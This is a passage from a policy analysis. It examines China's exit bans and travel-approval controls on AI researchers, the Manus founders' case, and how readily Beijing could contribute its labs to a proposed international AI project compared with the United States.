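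Foreign partners would do well to insist on written clearance before paying for anything. O'Melveny advises buyers of important Chinese technology to consider approaching the NDRC first, to avoid an order like the one Meta received. Under its measures, the office can reopen a cleared case if the parties obtained approval by deception, broke the conditions or changed their plans in a way that might affect national security. The last ground could be a serious problem for a research project, since its partners can hardly predict what they will be training in three years.

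## Exit bans and travel approval for AI staff

Controls on technology exports are hard to enforce without controls on people, because an engineer who takes a job abroad can carry away know-how that customs checks cannot detect. China uses two kinds of control on people, which news reports often treat as one. In a formal exit ban, an authority bars a particular person from leaving the country, and immigration officers stop that person at the border. Under a travel-approval arrangement, staff must ask permission before a trip, and some hand their passports to their employer. Exit bans have a basis in published law, but the approval system for private AI labs appears to have none, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources.

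### Who can ban a citizen from leaving

Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lists the citizens who may not leave China. They include people without valid travel documents, convicts who have not finished their sentences, criminal suspects and defendants, and people a court has barred over an unresolved civil case. Courts can also bar the legal representative of a company that has not paid a judgment debt, so a commercial dispute can keep a founder in the country.

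Two other clauses of Article 12 matter more to AI staff. Clause 5 lets the competent departments of the State Council bar anyone who may endanger national security and interests from leaving the country. Clause 6 covers any other case specified in a statute or administrative regulation. Because the State Council issues administrative regulations, it can add grounds for exit bans without a vote in the legislature, even though the Legislation Law requires compulsory measures that restrict personal freedom to be set by statute.

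Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced that Premier Li Qiang had signed State Council Order No. 841 in July 2026. The regulation, which took effect on 15 September, adds detail to the rules on exit and entry. Article 4 sets out three grounds for an exit ban, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

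| What the citizen did | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | The relevant State Council department, or the government of the person's home province once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the person's return to China |
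| Broke rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM or another relevant State Council department | No fixed term |

The export-control ground matters most to an AI lab. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), written for the law firm DLA Piper, notes that this ground has no time limit. A ban could apparently last until the department chose to lift it. The article also does not mention a conviction or a fine, so MOFCOM could probably find that someone had broken the rules and ban them from leaving in the same decision.

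An exit ban requires a violation, however, and a researcher who has only booked a flight to a conference has not exported anything. What counts as a violation depends largely on the technology export catalogue, whose new AI entries were still a draft in early December. If the final version restricts large models and agents, an engineer could face an open-ended ban for explaining a restricted training method to a colleague in Singapore without a licence. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, advise companies to check whether conversations, remote access or portable devices could count as transfers of controlled technology.

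The regulation may slow business even if officials rarely use it. *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), by the law firm CMS, says that Order No. 841 and the outbound investment rules together provide an express legal basis for travel bans in technology-export cases. The firm expects Chinese companies to become more cautious about technology-export deals and foreign partners to wait longer for them.

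All three grounds apply only to Chinese citizens. China does not recognise dual nationality, and a citizen who settles abroad and acquires another nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality. Article 4 therefore does not cover a lab's American or Singaporean researchers, even those born in China. Officials can still stop foreigners from leaving if they are criminal suspects or if a court has barred them from leaving.

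### Written notice, with an exception for national security

Under Article 6, the authority that decides on a ban must promptly tell the immigration authorities to enforce it. It must also tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban, and how to seek redress. This is an improvement for people who would otherwise have learned of a ban only when a border officer turned them back.

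Song and Guan describe the notice as coming before the ban begins. The text doesn't clearly require that, because it sets no deadline for informing the person. The deciding authority can also withhold notice altogether if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Border officers then tell the person only what the authority has told them to say.

Officials could easily fit an AI case into that exception, since China counts technological security as part of national security. A researcher who received a notice could ask the ministry to reconsider and then sue, as with other administrative decisions. Without a notice, the researcher would struggle to know which ministry to challenge, let alone which facts to dispute.

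### Can a job alone be a reason for a ban?

Song and Guan write that officials may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China gave a similar reassurance in September, saying the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not citizens with legitimate reasons to travel.

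Many people were not reassured. A Beijing resident quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) began to panic only when social media filled with warnings about 15 September. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objects mainly to the ground for exit bans that covers conduct abroad. It points out that the procedure involves no court, charge or defence, and that people may learn they are banned from leaving only after they have come home. It fears that attending a rally or giving an interview abroad might be enough for a ban.

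The group's procedural complaint is sound. Article 4 requires "unlawful or criminal activities" abroad, but does not specify whose law applies or require a verdict. The examples of rallies and interviews are predictions. The regulation has been in force for less than three months, and there appears to be no public case yet under either this ground or the export-control one.

Han Kun's lawyers are right about Order No. 841, because its export-control ground requires a violation, but Article 12(5) of the older law requires none. A department could decide that an engineer who knew the details of an unreleased model might endanger national security by leaving, based almost entirely on the engineer's job. Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law gives the state security ministry a similar power over citizens who might endanger national security or seriously damage national interests once abroad.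 Both powers predate Order No. 841 and remain in force, so the order makes an AI researcher who has broken no rule safer from a ban only if officials choose to rely on it.

### Passports at DeepSeek and permission to travel

The first reports of travel controls at private AI labs came in March 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous. Osawa and Liu, in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, cited three people familiar with the company who said that its executives had barred some research staff from traveling abroad freely. Other outlets reported that staff had to give up their passports. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* put the company's staff at about 130. It added that nobody had confirmed how many of them were affected or whether the restrictions were the company's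 idea or the government's.

Either explanation is plausible. DeepSeek had an obvious commercial reason to keep its researchers away from foreign recruiters. But in the same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, though not banning them from going. The officials feared that travellers might leak secrets, American companies might acquire valuable technology, or Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

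Employers have little legal basis for keeping their staff's passports. The Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, and Article 9 of the Labour Contract Law forbids employers to keep workers' identity cards or other documents. DeepSeek could argue that its staff agreed, and an engineer who wanted to stay on good terms with the company would be unlikely to complain to the labour authorities.

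The practice is better established in the state sector, where companies and government offices commonly keep the passports of senior staff and approve their private trips. Song and Guan explain that even there, failing to get an employer's approval or to return a passport is generally an internal disciplinary matter. Border officers can stop the person only if a competent authority has formally imposed a ban and notified them. An employer's permission to travel does not cancel a ban.

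In May 2026 Bloomberg reported a much broader system of travel controls. Government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to the version of the report published by ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). They included founders, researchers and executives. Before this, some AI engineers had to report their travel plans, but not necessarily wait for permission.

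Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and did not say how many people were on the list. Neither the companies nor the industry ministry responded to requests for comment. The report said that staff at state-owned companies hand over their passports, but it did not say that Alibaba's staff had done so. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* presented the approvals as an extension of the curbs at DeepSeek. Officials may have seen them that way, but DeepSeek's executives reportedly ordered the earlier curbs, whereas the state ordered the approvals.

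Bloomberg's sources say officials select people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or place of work. If so, the approval system restricts people because of the work they do, which lawyers at Han Kun say a formal ban may not do.

The legal basis for the system is unclear. The approvals began months before Order No. 841 took effect, and Song and Guan say the order did not create a completely new exit-approval regime. The most plausible basis is the State Secrets Law, which requires people in posts that handle state secrets to get approval before going abroad and restricts their travel for a period after they leave the post. The law would cover an engineer who did classified work for the government, but not clearly one who trained a chatbot, unless officials had classified the model, and there is no public sign that they have.

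It is also not known what happens to a person on the list who books a flight without asking for approval. A department could respond with a formal ban under Article 12(5), which would make the approval requirement enforceable at the border. That possibility probably makes most people ask first. Employers can also refuse leave, and they depend on the government for their stock listings and licences.

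By September, the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives also needed approval even for short trips, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (2026), a Taiwanese account of another Bloomberg report. It was unclear whether the requirement applied to the families of everyone on the list. The Ukrainian site InternetUA adds that two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already informed several specialists, and that Beijing planned to lengthen the list over time. A spouse who has never handled controlled technology cannot have broken the export rules, so the family requirement is even harder to trace to Order No. 841.

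### Manus's founders go to Beijing and cannot leave

The best-documented restrictions on individuals are those on Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, the co-founder and chief scientist of Manus, a start-up that moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta. Both were living in Singapore when the NDRC summoned them to a meeting in Beijing in March 2026. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report citing three people with knowledge of the matter.

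The Wall Street Journal had described the instruction as advice not to leave, which the founders could in theory have ignored. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao later called the restriction *biankong*, or "border control", the usual Chinese term for a ban that border officers enforce. A formal ban therefore seems more likely, but no authority published one. Order No. 841 did not exist yet, and the security review measures do not provide for exit bans, so the NDRC or another department would probably have had to rely on Article 12(5) to impose one.

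Both men now appear to be free to travel. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said in October that the restrictions on them had ended. Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore, and was in Singapore on 28 September when Manus launched a new version of its product. On 3 December, Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) repeated that officials had lifted the restrictions on both founders. The evidence is stronger for Xiao, since there is no comparable report of a trip by Ji.

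The restriction on Xiao lasted about six months at most. By the time it is known to have ended, Meta had given up Manus and the company was independent again. Officials may well have kept the founders from leaving China until the deal was undone, but nobody has confirmed that this was the condition for lifting the restriction.

An exit ban works only on someone who is in China. Chinese officials had no power to detain Xiao and Ji in Singapore, and could keep them in China only because they answered the summons. Another founder who has moved abroad might now decline a similar summons, or send a lawyer instead.

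### Recruitment, returns from abroad and conferences

No published figures show how the controls have affected recruitment. ThePrint's version of the Bloomberg report suggests that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* similarly says the policy could have the opposite of its intended effect. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither report identifies anyone who left or turned down a job because of the controls.

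There is slightly more evidence about founders. The Information reported that the Manus investigation had led some AI start-ups to consider leaving China or moving part of their operations to Singapore. Their founders wanted to sell globally and raise money from American venture capitalists. Others were content to stay and raise money in China and the rest of Asia. The investigation had cast doubt on a popular way for founders to cash out, so the interest in leaving is not clear evidence about travel controls.

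Manus has had no trouble attracting applicants. Xiao said it received more than a thousand CVs within a day of its September launch, and in October it advertised 17 jobs, all based in Beijing. This is weak evidence about the people Beijing most wants to keep, because few applicants for ordinary jobs are likely to be on an approval list, and senior researchers have more foreign offers to give up.

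The travel approvals give researchers in China little reason to change employer, because the state reportedly lists individuals and could keep someone on the list after a move from DeepSeek to Alibaba. The approvals should have the most effect on people who are still abroad. A Chinese researcher in California who is considering a job in Hangzhou must now ask whether it would be difficult for them and their family to leave China again.

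Some researchers have returned to China despite the travel restrictions. In December 2025, nine months after the reports about DeepSeek's passports, Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. His appointment came before the approval system became public, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the 2026 controls. American immigration policy also complicates any comparison, because researchers who have trouble getting or renewing a US visa may return to China even if they dislike its travel rules.

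Evidence on conferences is also thin. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but did not report that officials had stopped him. A researcher who needs approval may not get it in time to present a paper, and organisers cannot easily tell this apart from a visa problem or a lack of interest. Chinese labs publish many of their papers and models online, so missing a conference mainly means missing conversations with other researchers and job offers, some of which officials presumably want to prevent.

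### Sending researchers to a joint project

If a joint project were based in China, exit bans could stop researchers from emigrating when they heard that the state planned to take over their lab, but not from joining a competitor in Shenzhen, starting a company or quitting work altogether. Those who remained at the lab could do the minimum, and officials would find it hard to prove that an engineer had withheld a good idea.

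Officials who wanted a founder's signature could keep the founder in China while they negotiated, as they may have done with Xiao. This would affect a founder with a home and business abroad more than it would affect Liang, whose company is in Hangzhou.

Beijing would have to relax the controls for the people it most wants to keep if a project were based in Geneva or Singapore. Suppose 40 Chinese researchers spent three years there, each with a spouse and one child. If the approval requirement covered families, officials would need to clear 120 people, and perhaps clear them again after every visit home. Officials might prefer the families to stay in China to ensure the researchers returned. Many researchers would then refuse the posting, and foreign partners would worry that officials could pressure those who accepted.

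Because the approval system is informal, agencies could approve the whole group without changing any law if the leadership wanted the project. Xiao's return to Singapore suggests that they can also lift restrictions quickly once they have what they want. But officials could withdraw permission just as informally. A researcher who went home for the Spring Festival might be unable to return to Geneva, and the project would lose a member of staff with no published decision to dispute.

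A researcher who answered a colleague's question about a restricted technique without an export licence could face an exit ban of unlimited length on their next visit to China. Cautious researchers would therefore say as little as possible, which would defeat the purpose of sending them. To prevent this, China would need to give the project a written licence that covered explanations and informal discussions as well as files, and to state which topics remained off limits.

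Foreign governments could also ask for a treaty clause letting seconded staff and their families enter and leave China freely during the project. Beijing might accept one with an exception for national security, since Chinese law already has such exceptions to the rule that people must be notified of an exit ban. The partners would then have to decide how many essential jobs to give to staff who might be stopped from leaving China after a holiday there.

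## Could Beijing contribute its labs more easily than a democracy?

No joint project yet exists that Chinese officials could clear researchers to join, and neither Beijing nor Washington appears to have proposed one. The published plans come mainly from researchers and think tanks, and a member state's obligations would differ greatly from one plan to another.

### Proposals for a joint project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one of the most demanding plans. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single secure facility would have a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. Member states would forbid all other training runs above a certain size, and cloud companies would enforce the ban. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which today's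 leading models almost certainly exceed. It names the United States and China as possible champions of the plan and Singapore as a possible site, but does not address whether a ban is politically feasible.

To join MAGIC, Beijing would have to contribute staff and end frontier development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and every other Chinese lab. Ending development might be easier than contributing staff, because Chinese regulators are good at stopping companies from doing things and could monitor the country's large data centres for forbidden training runs.

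Other plans use the label "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European states run together near Geneva. The LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites the Simon Institute's count of 14 prominent proposals with this label, ranging from an institute that tests models to a joint effort to build them. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage favours pooling many countries' and companies' resources in one civilian effort. Its members would begin with secure chips and data centres, then work on safety, and only later combine their work on making models more capable. Brundage concedes the idea has a low "policy readiness level".

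Some plans leave China out, at least at first. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes starting with EU and EEA states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a project led by the United States and its allies, which might later absorb the remaining frontier projects. Chatham House describes a more modest body that could arrange for researchers to test companies' models. China could take part by granting access to its companies' models, without contributing a lab.

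### What China has offered and agreed to

China has founded its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). No major Western democracy was among the founders. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

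WAICO has a council, a secretariat and a mandate that covers training, technical standards and open-source software, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World. The published accounts of its functions do not mention a shared laboratory or model. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* calls WAICO an "infrastructure-and-capacity initiative" for developing countries.

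Xi Jinping's speech at the launch was similar. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to the translation in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan 2026). He called for a "symphony of international cooperation" but did not propose sharing labs or unpublished models. Sheehan suspects that China will follow through less on even these promises than it has on its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, because government revenue is tighter.

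Xi's talks with President Trump have dealt with safety and rivalry. At their September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

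US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise limits how each country uses its own AI and involves no joint development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The two governments are unlikely to share a training cluster soon while they are still in dispute over chips.

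### Why Beijing might find it easier

If the Chinese leadership nevertheless decided to join a project, the Politburo Standing Committee could approve it at one meeting, and its decision would bind every agency whose permission a lab needs. No opposition party could campaign against the plan, and Chinese courts would probably not stop it.

Officials could also use several instruments at once. A founder who hesitated might learn in the same week that the securities regulator had postponed the lab's listing, that an American fund could not invest, and that a travel request needed more time. With little to challenge in court, the founder might then invite officials in, as HNA did. Beijing has never combined its powers against an AI lab like this, but it has used each of them against a technology company or its staff.

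China's atomic bomb programme is the classic example of what the leadership can do when it makes something a priority. *China Builds the Bomb* (Lewis and Xue, 1988) describes how, by 1962, the work involved many ministries and provinces that did not cooperate well. That November the leadership created a special commission of 15 senior officials under Premier Zhou Enlai, which could give orders to all of them. China tested its first bomb less than two years later, on 16 October 1964.

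### What could slow Beijing down

Ministries and provinces do not always act together. Lieberthal and Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of large energy projects, found that authority below the top leaders was fragmented. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. Officials have to bargain, and a project can stall or change drastically unless a top leader keeps pushing it. Mertha's "Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0" (2009) added that journalists, activists and dissenting officials had influenced decisions on dams.

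Both works describe a less centralised leadership than today's. Xi has since moved many decisions into party commissions, including one for science and technology created in 2023. The old bargaining is therefore more likely to weaken a decision on a joint project after it is made than to prevent it. An agency can comply while contributing very little, for example by approving the export of last year's model and classifying this year's as core technology.

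AI already shows signs of such rivalry. The internet regulator has long run China's World Internet Conference, while Shanghai's city government leads the World AI Conference and the foreign ministry handles the international side. Sheehan believes this competition affects how ministries take part. Provinces and cities also compete for talent, as Yu describes, so Hangzhou might object if DeepSeek's researchers moved to an international centre in Shanghai.

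A state-backed programme can fail badly when local officials lead it, as a chip factory project in Wuhan did. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, or HSMC, began in 2017 with a district government's backing and a plan to invest 128 billion yuan. It hired a famous former executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but its private founders had no real experience of making chips, and the money ran out. The district took the company over in November 2020. Three months later it told the remaining staff to leave, and the factory never went into production.

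The premier gave the bomb programme constant attention, and its scientists worked where the state assigned them. The officials funding HSMC could not judge what they were paying for, and taking over the company did not give them that expertise. A joint AI project would probably also get attention from the top, but its researchers, unlike the bomb scientists, would be free to resign.

Money is another constraint, though a weaker one than it first appears. If private investors pulled out of a lab that the state had committed to a joint project, the state could replace some of their capital. Chen reports that it already dominates Chinese private equity. But the sums are large. In 2026, DeepSeek raised about 127.5 billion yuan from its founder and other non-state investors, more than twice the national AI fund's starting capital.

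The leadership may also not want to share its labs. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would lack traction without impressive Chinese models. A model from a joint project would bring China less credit than Kimi does. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, quoted in India's World, describes Chinese openness as "openness to the diffusion of Chinese capabilities". That description covers giving away finished models but not the team that makes them.

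Even the release of finished models may not last. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* predicts that releases will continue for now but says this depends on conditions that could change. Asia Society found lab leaders more confident about continued releases than recent reports of possible export restrictions seemed to justify.

On the other hand, China has more to gain from pooling because its labs trail the American leaders by a few months and cannot buy the best chips. A joint project could give them better hardware and ideas. Washington would be putting its lead at risk, and Bessent said that American labs needed to keep that lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. The American government might therefore be harder to persuade than the Chinese one.

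### What an American president could order

An American president has some strong powers over companies, but independent courts can review their use. The most relevant power comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government require a company to accept a national defence contract and fill it before other orders. A president could use it to move a joint project to the front of a cloud company's queue for computing power.

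It is much less clear that the act could make a lab hand over its model weights, which most labs do not sell. The act excludes employment contracts, so the president could not use it to assign researchers to the project. Lawyers would also have to explain how sharing a lab with China served American defence. China's mobilisation law raises the same difficulty, since Beijing would have to explain how sharing a lab with America served Chinese defence.

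Seizing a company without a statute is risky for an American president. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued. On 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to seize the mills, and the government returned them. Five years before the seizure, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it.

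Congress could authorise the seizure of an AI lab, but the government would have to pay. The takings clause of the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts usually set this at market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that the clause can protect trade secrets. An American lab therefore has a clearer claim to compensation for its unpublished weights and training methods than a Chinese lab does, since Chinese expropriation law does not plainly cover such assets.

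In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how far US officials could pressure an AI lab. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

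Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its chronology on the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses", and the company refused. Officials had reportedly also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, but apparently never did. On 3 March Hegseth instead declared that using Claude in his department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

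Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised national-security work.

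The Pentagon could therefore stop using Claude and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work. But it did not get the contract terms it had demanded, and Anthropic kept its models and staff. A Chinese lab could hardly refuse the defence ministry in public, let alone sue it and partly win. The September ruling is still a warning to American companies, because it suggests that judges will often defer to officials on national security.

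Some democracies are less constrained than the United States. In April 2025 the British Parliament took one day to pass a law that let ministers direct the operations of British Steel, which belonged to the Chinese company Jingye. A government with a parliamentary majority can legislate as fast as China's Standing Committee, but Beijing's officials can often get what they want without legislating.

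### How fast and how fully Beijing could supply each item

The ratings in the table are rough judgements for a case in which China's leadership sincerely wants the project and the lab's founder is reluctant but not defiant.

| What the project needs | Beijing's best instrument | How fast | How fully | Nearest American equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate control | Purchase from owners under regulatory pressure; a new statute if they refuse | Months; a year or more by statute | Fully on paper | Purchase, or an act of Congress |
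| People | Travel approval, pay and persuasion | Weeks for permission; months to recruit | Partly | Pay and persuasion |
| Weights and code | Regulatory pressure on the founder | Weeks | Weights almost fully; code and know-how partly | Negotiation, or an act of Congress with compensation |
| Computing power | Assignment of state-linked data centres | Months | Large amounts, but of weaker chips | Defense Production Act orders |
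| Data | Clearance from the internet regulator | Months | Partly | Purchase or licence |
| Permission to share abroad | Export licences and investment clearances | Days to weeks | Almost fully | Export licences |

Beijing's advantage over Washington is greatest in corporate control, because it can press owners to sell without issuing an order they could challenge. But a joint project could do without corporate control more easily than any other item. A lab still controlled by its founder could sign a contract to supply models and staff, and its researchers would have less reason to leave. Beijing would do better to take formal control only if the founder broke the contract.

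Neither Beijing nor a democratic government can force researchers to have good ideas, so the project would have to offer interesting work and good pay in either country. Beijing's control over who leaves the country would not help it recruit. China might do better if the site were in Shanghai or Hangzhou, where its researchers would need no travel approval, but other countries would then find it harder to recruit.

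Model weights would be the quickest asset to hand over, since a lab can copy the file in hours once its founder agrees. Partners could partly check the copy by comparing it with the service that the lab sells to the public. If the copy performed noticeably worse, the lab would have to explain why. This test would not reveal a better model that the lab had never released. The training code and the engineers' explanations would take much longer to hand over, and the lab could more easily leave them incomplete.

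State-linked data centres could supply plenty of computing power, but the quality of their chips is the difficulty. Four Huawei chips match one of Nvidia's, according to an estimate in the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. On that ratio, 100,000 Huawei chips would match about 25,000 Nvidia chips, and engineers would have to connect four times as many machines. If the United States were a partner, it could improve China's contribution by licensing better chips, but it would have to trust China not to use them for anything else.

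Data would take longer to transfer than its size alone would require, because publishers' licence terms and users' rights would still apply after the internet regulator had cleared the transfer. The project could avoid some of these problems by keeping the data in China and training part of a model there. The state could also add data from its own ministries and hospitals, though it would probably withhold anything it considered sensitive.

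Permission is the easiest item for Beijing, because officials could finish the usual procedures in a few days if the leadership wanted them to. An American president could move almost as fast, since the Commerce Department answers to the president.

So Beijing would have a real advantage over a democracy if a company were unwilling to contribute, but little or none if the researchers were unwilling. For a project that mainly needed computing power, the United States would probably be the more valuable contributor, because it can get better chips.

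### Promises that either government could break

Beijing's partners would also worry that it could withdraw a lab as easily as it had ordered the lab to join. The leadership would need no vote and might not announce the change. Officials could stop renewing travel approvals and tell the founder by phone to cooperate less.

China has faced this problem as the recipient of another state's help. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype atomic bomb, but it broke the promise in 1959 and withdrew its advisers the next year. This delayed the Chinese programme but did not end it, because China kept the knowledge the advisers had already passed on.

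In a joint AI project, China could likewise bring its researchers home or disconnect a data centre, but it could not take back weights that its partners had already copied or techniques that their engineers had learned. A cautious partner would therefore ask for weights, code and explanations early, and avoid depending on Chinese computers for a training run that takes months. Beijing would have equally good reasons to hand over the weights, code and explanations last.

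China could also contribute some labs, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and keep others, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. This would be a serious violation under MAGIC, which gives the joint project a monopoly, but would break no rule in a project without one. The Chinese team at the joint facility could make the violation worse by passing on what it learned there. Brundage worries about such "rogue projects" and suggests dividing up technical secrets so that no single defector knows them all. He admits that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

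Inspectors would look for a hidden team mainly through its computers. Suppose the joint project trains a model on 200,000 chips in three months, and a member has secretly kept 20,000 equivalent chips. The hidden team would need 30 months to repeat the run:

(200,000 × 3) ÷ 20,000 = 30

But if better methods later cut the computing needed to a sixth, the hidden team could do it in five months. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose lowering the legal limit as methods improve. Inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters in a country that treats many of its facilities as state secrets.

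Economists have long argued that limits on a ruler can make the ruler's promises more valuable. North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) argues that the English Crown could borrow much more after the revolution of 1688 because Parliament and independent courts made it harder for the Crown to default. Historians dispute how much of the change this explains, but the same reasoning applies to Beijing. Its promise would be worth more if a Chinese lab or its foreign partners could enforce the agreement against the state. Beijing could accept foreign arbitration, but it would still decide whether to obey the award.

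American promises are not very secure either. The United States withdrew from the international fusion project ITER during the design phase in the late 1990s, when Congress would not keep paying, and returned in 2003, the year China joined. In 2008 Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for it. A new president may also abandon a predecessor's agreement. Xi has no term limit and could in principle keep a policy going for longer, although the policy might not survive him.

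Courts can also make a democracy's contribution less reliable. If a president committed a lab by executive order, its owners could sue, and a ruling like the one on the steel mills might return the lab to them two months later. American agencies can also cut off foreigners' access quickly, as they did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. India's World notes that they lifted the restriction once further safeguards were in place.

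Partners could usually see an American reversal coming more easily than a Chinese one. Congress debates budgets in public, and a company can publicly object to an order and sue, as Anthropic did. In China the first sign might be that licences had stopped arriving. The difference is smaller for secret military programmes, which either country could run alongside a joint project. With either government, partners could protect themselves by releasing the project's results in stages, so that a member who left early would lose access to the next model.
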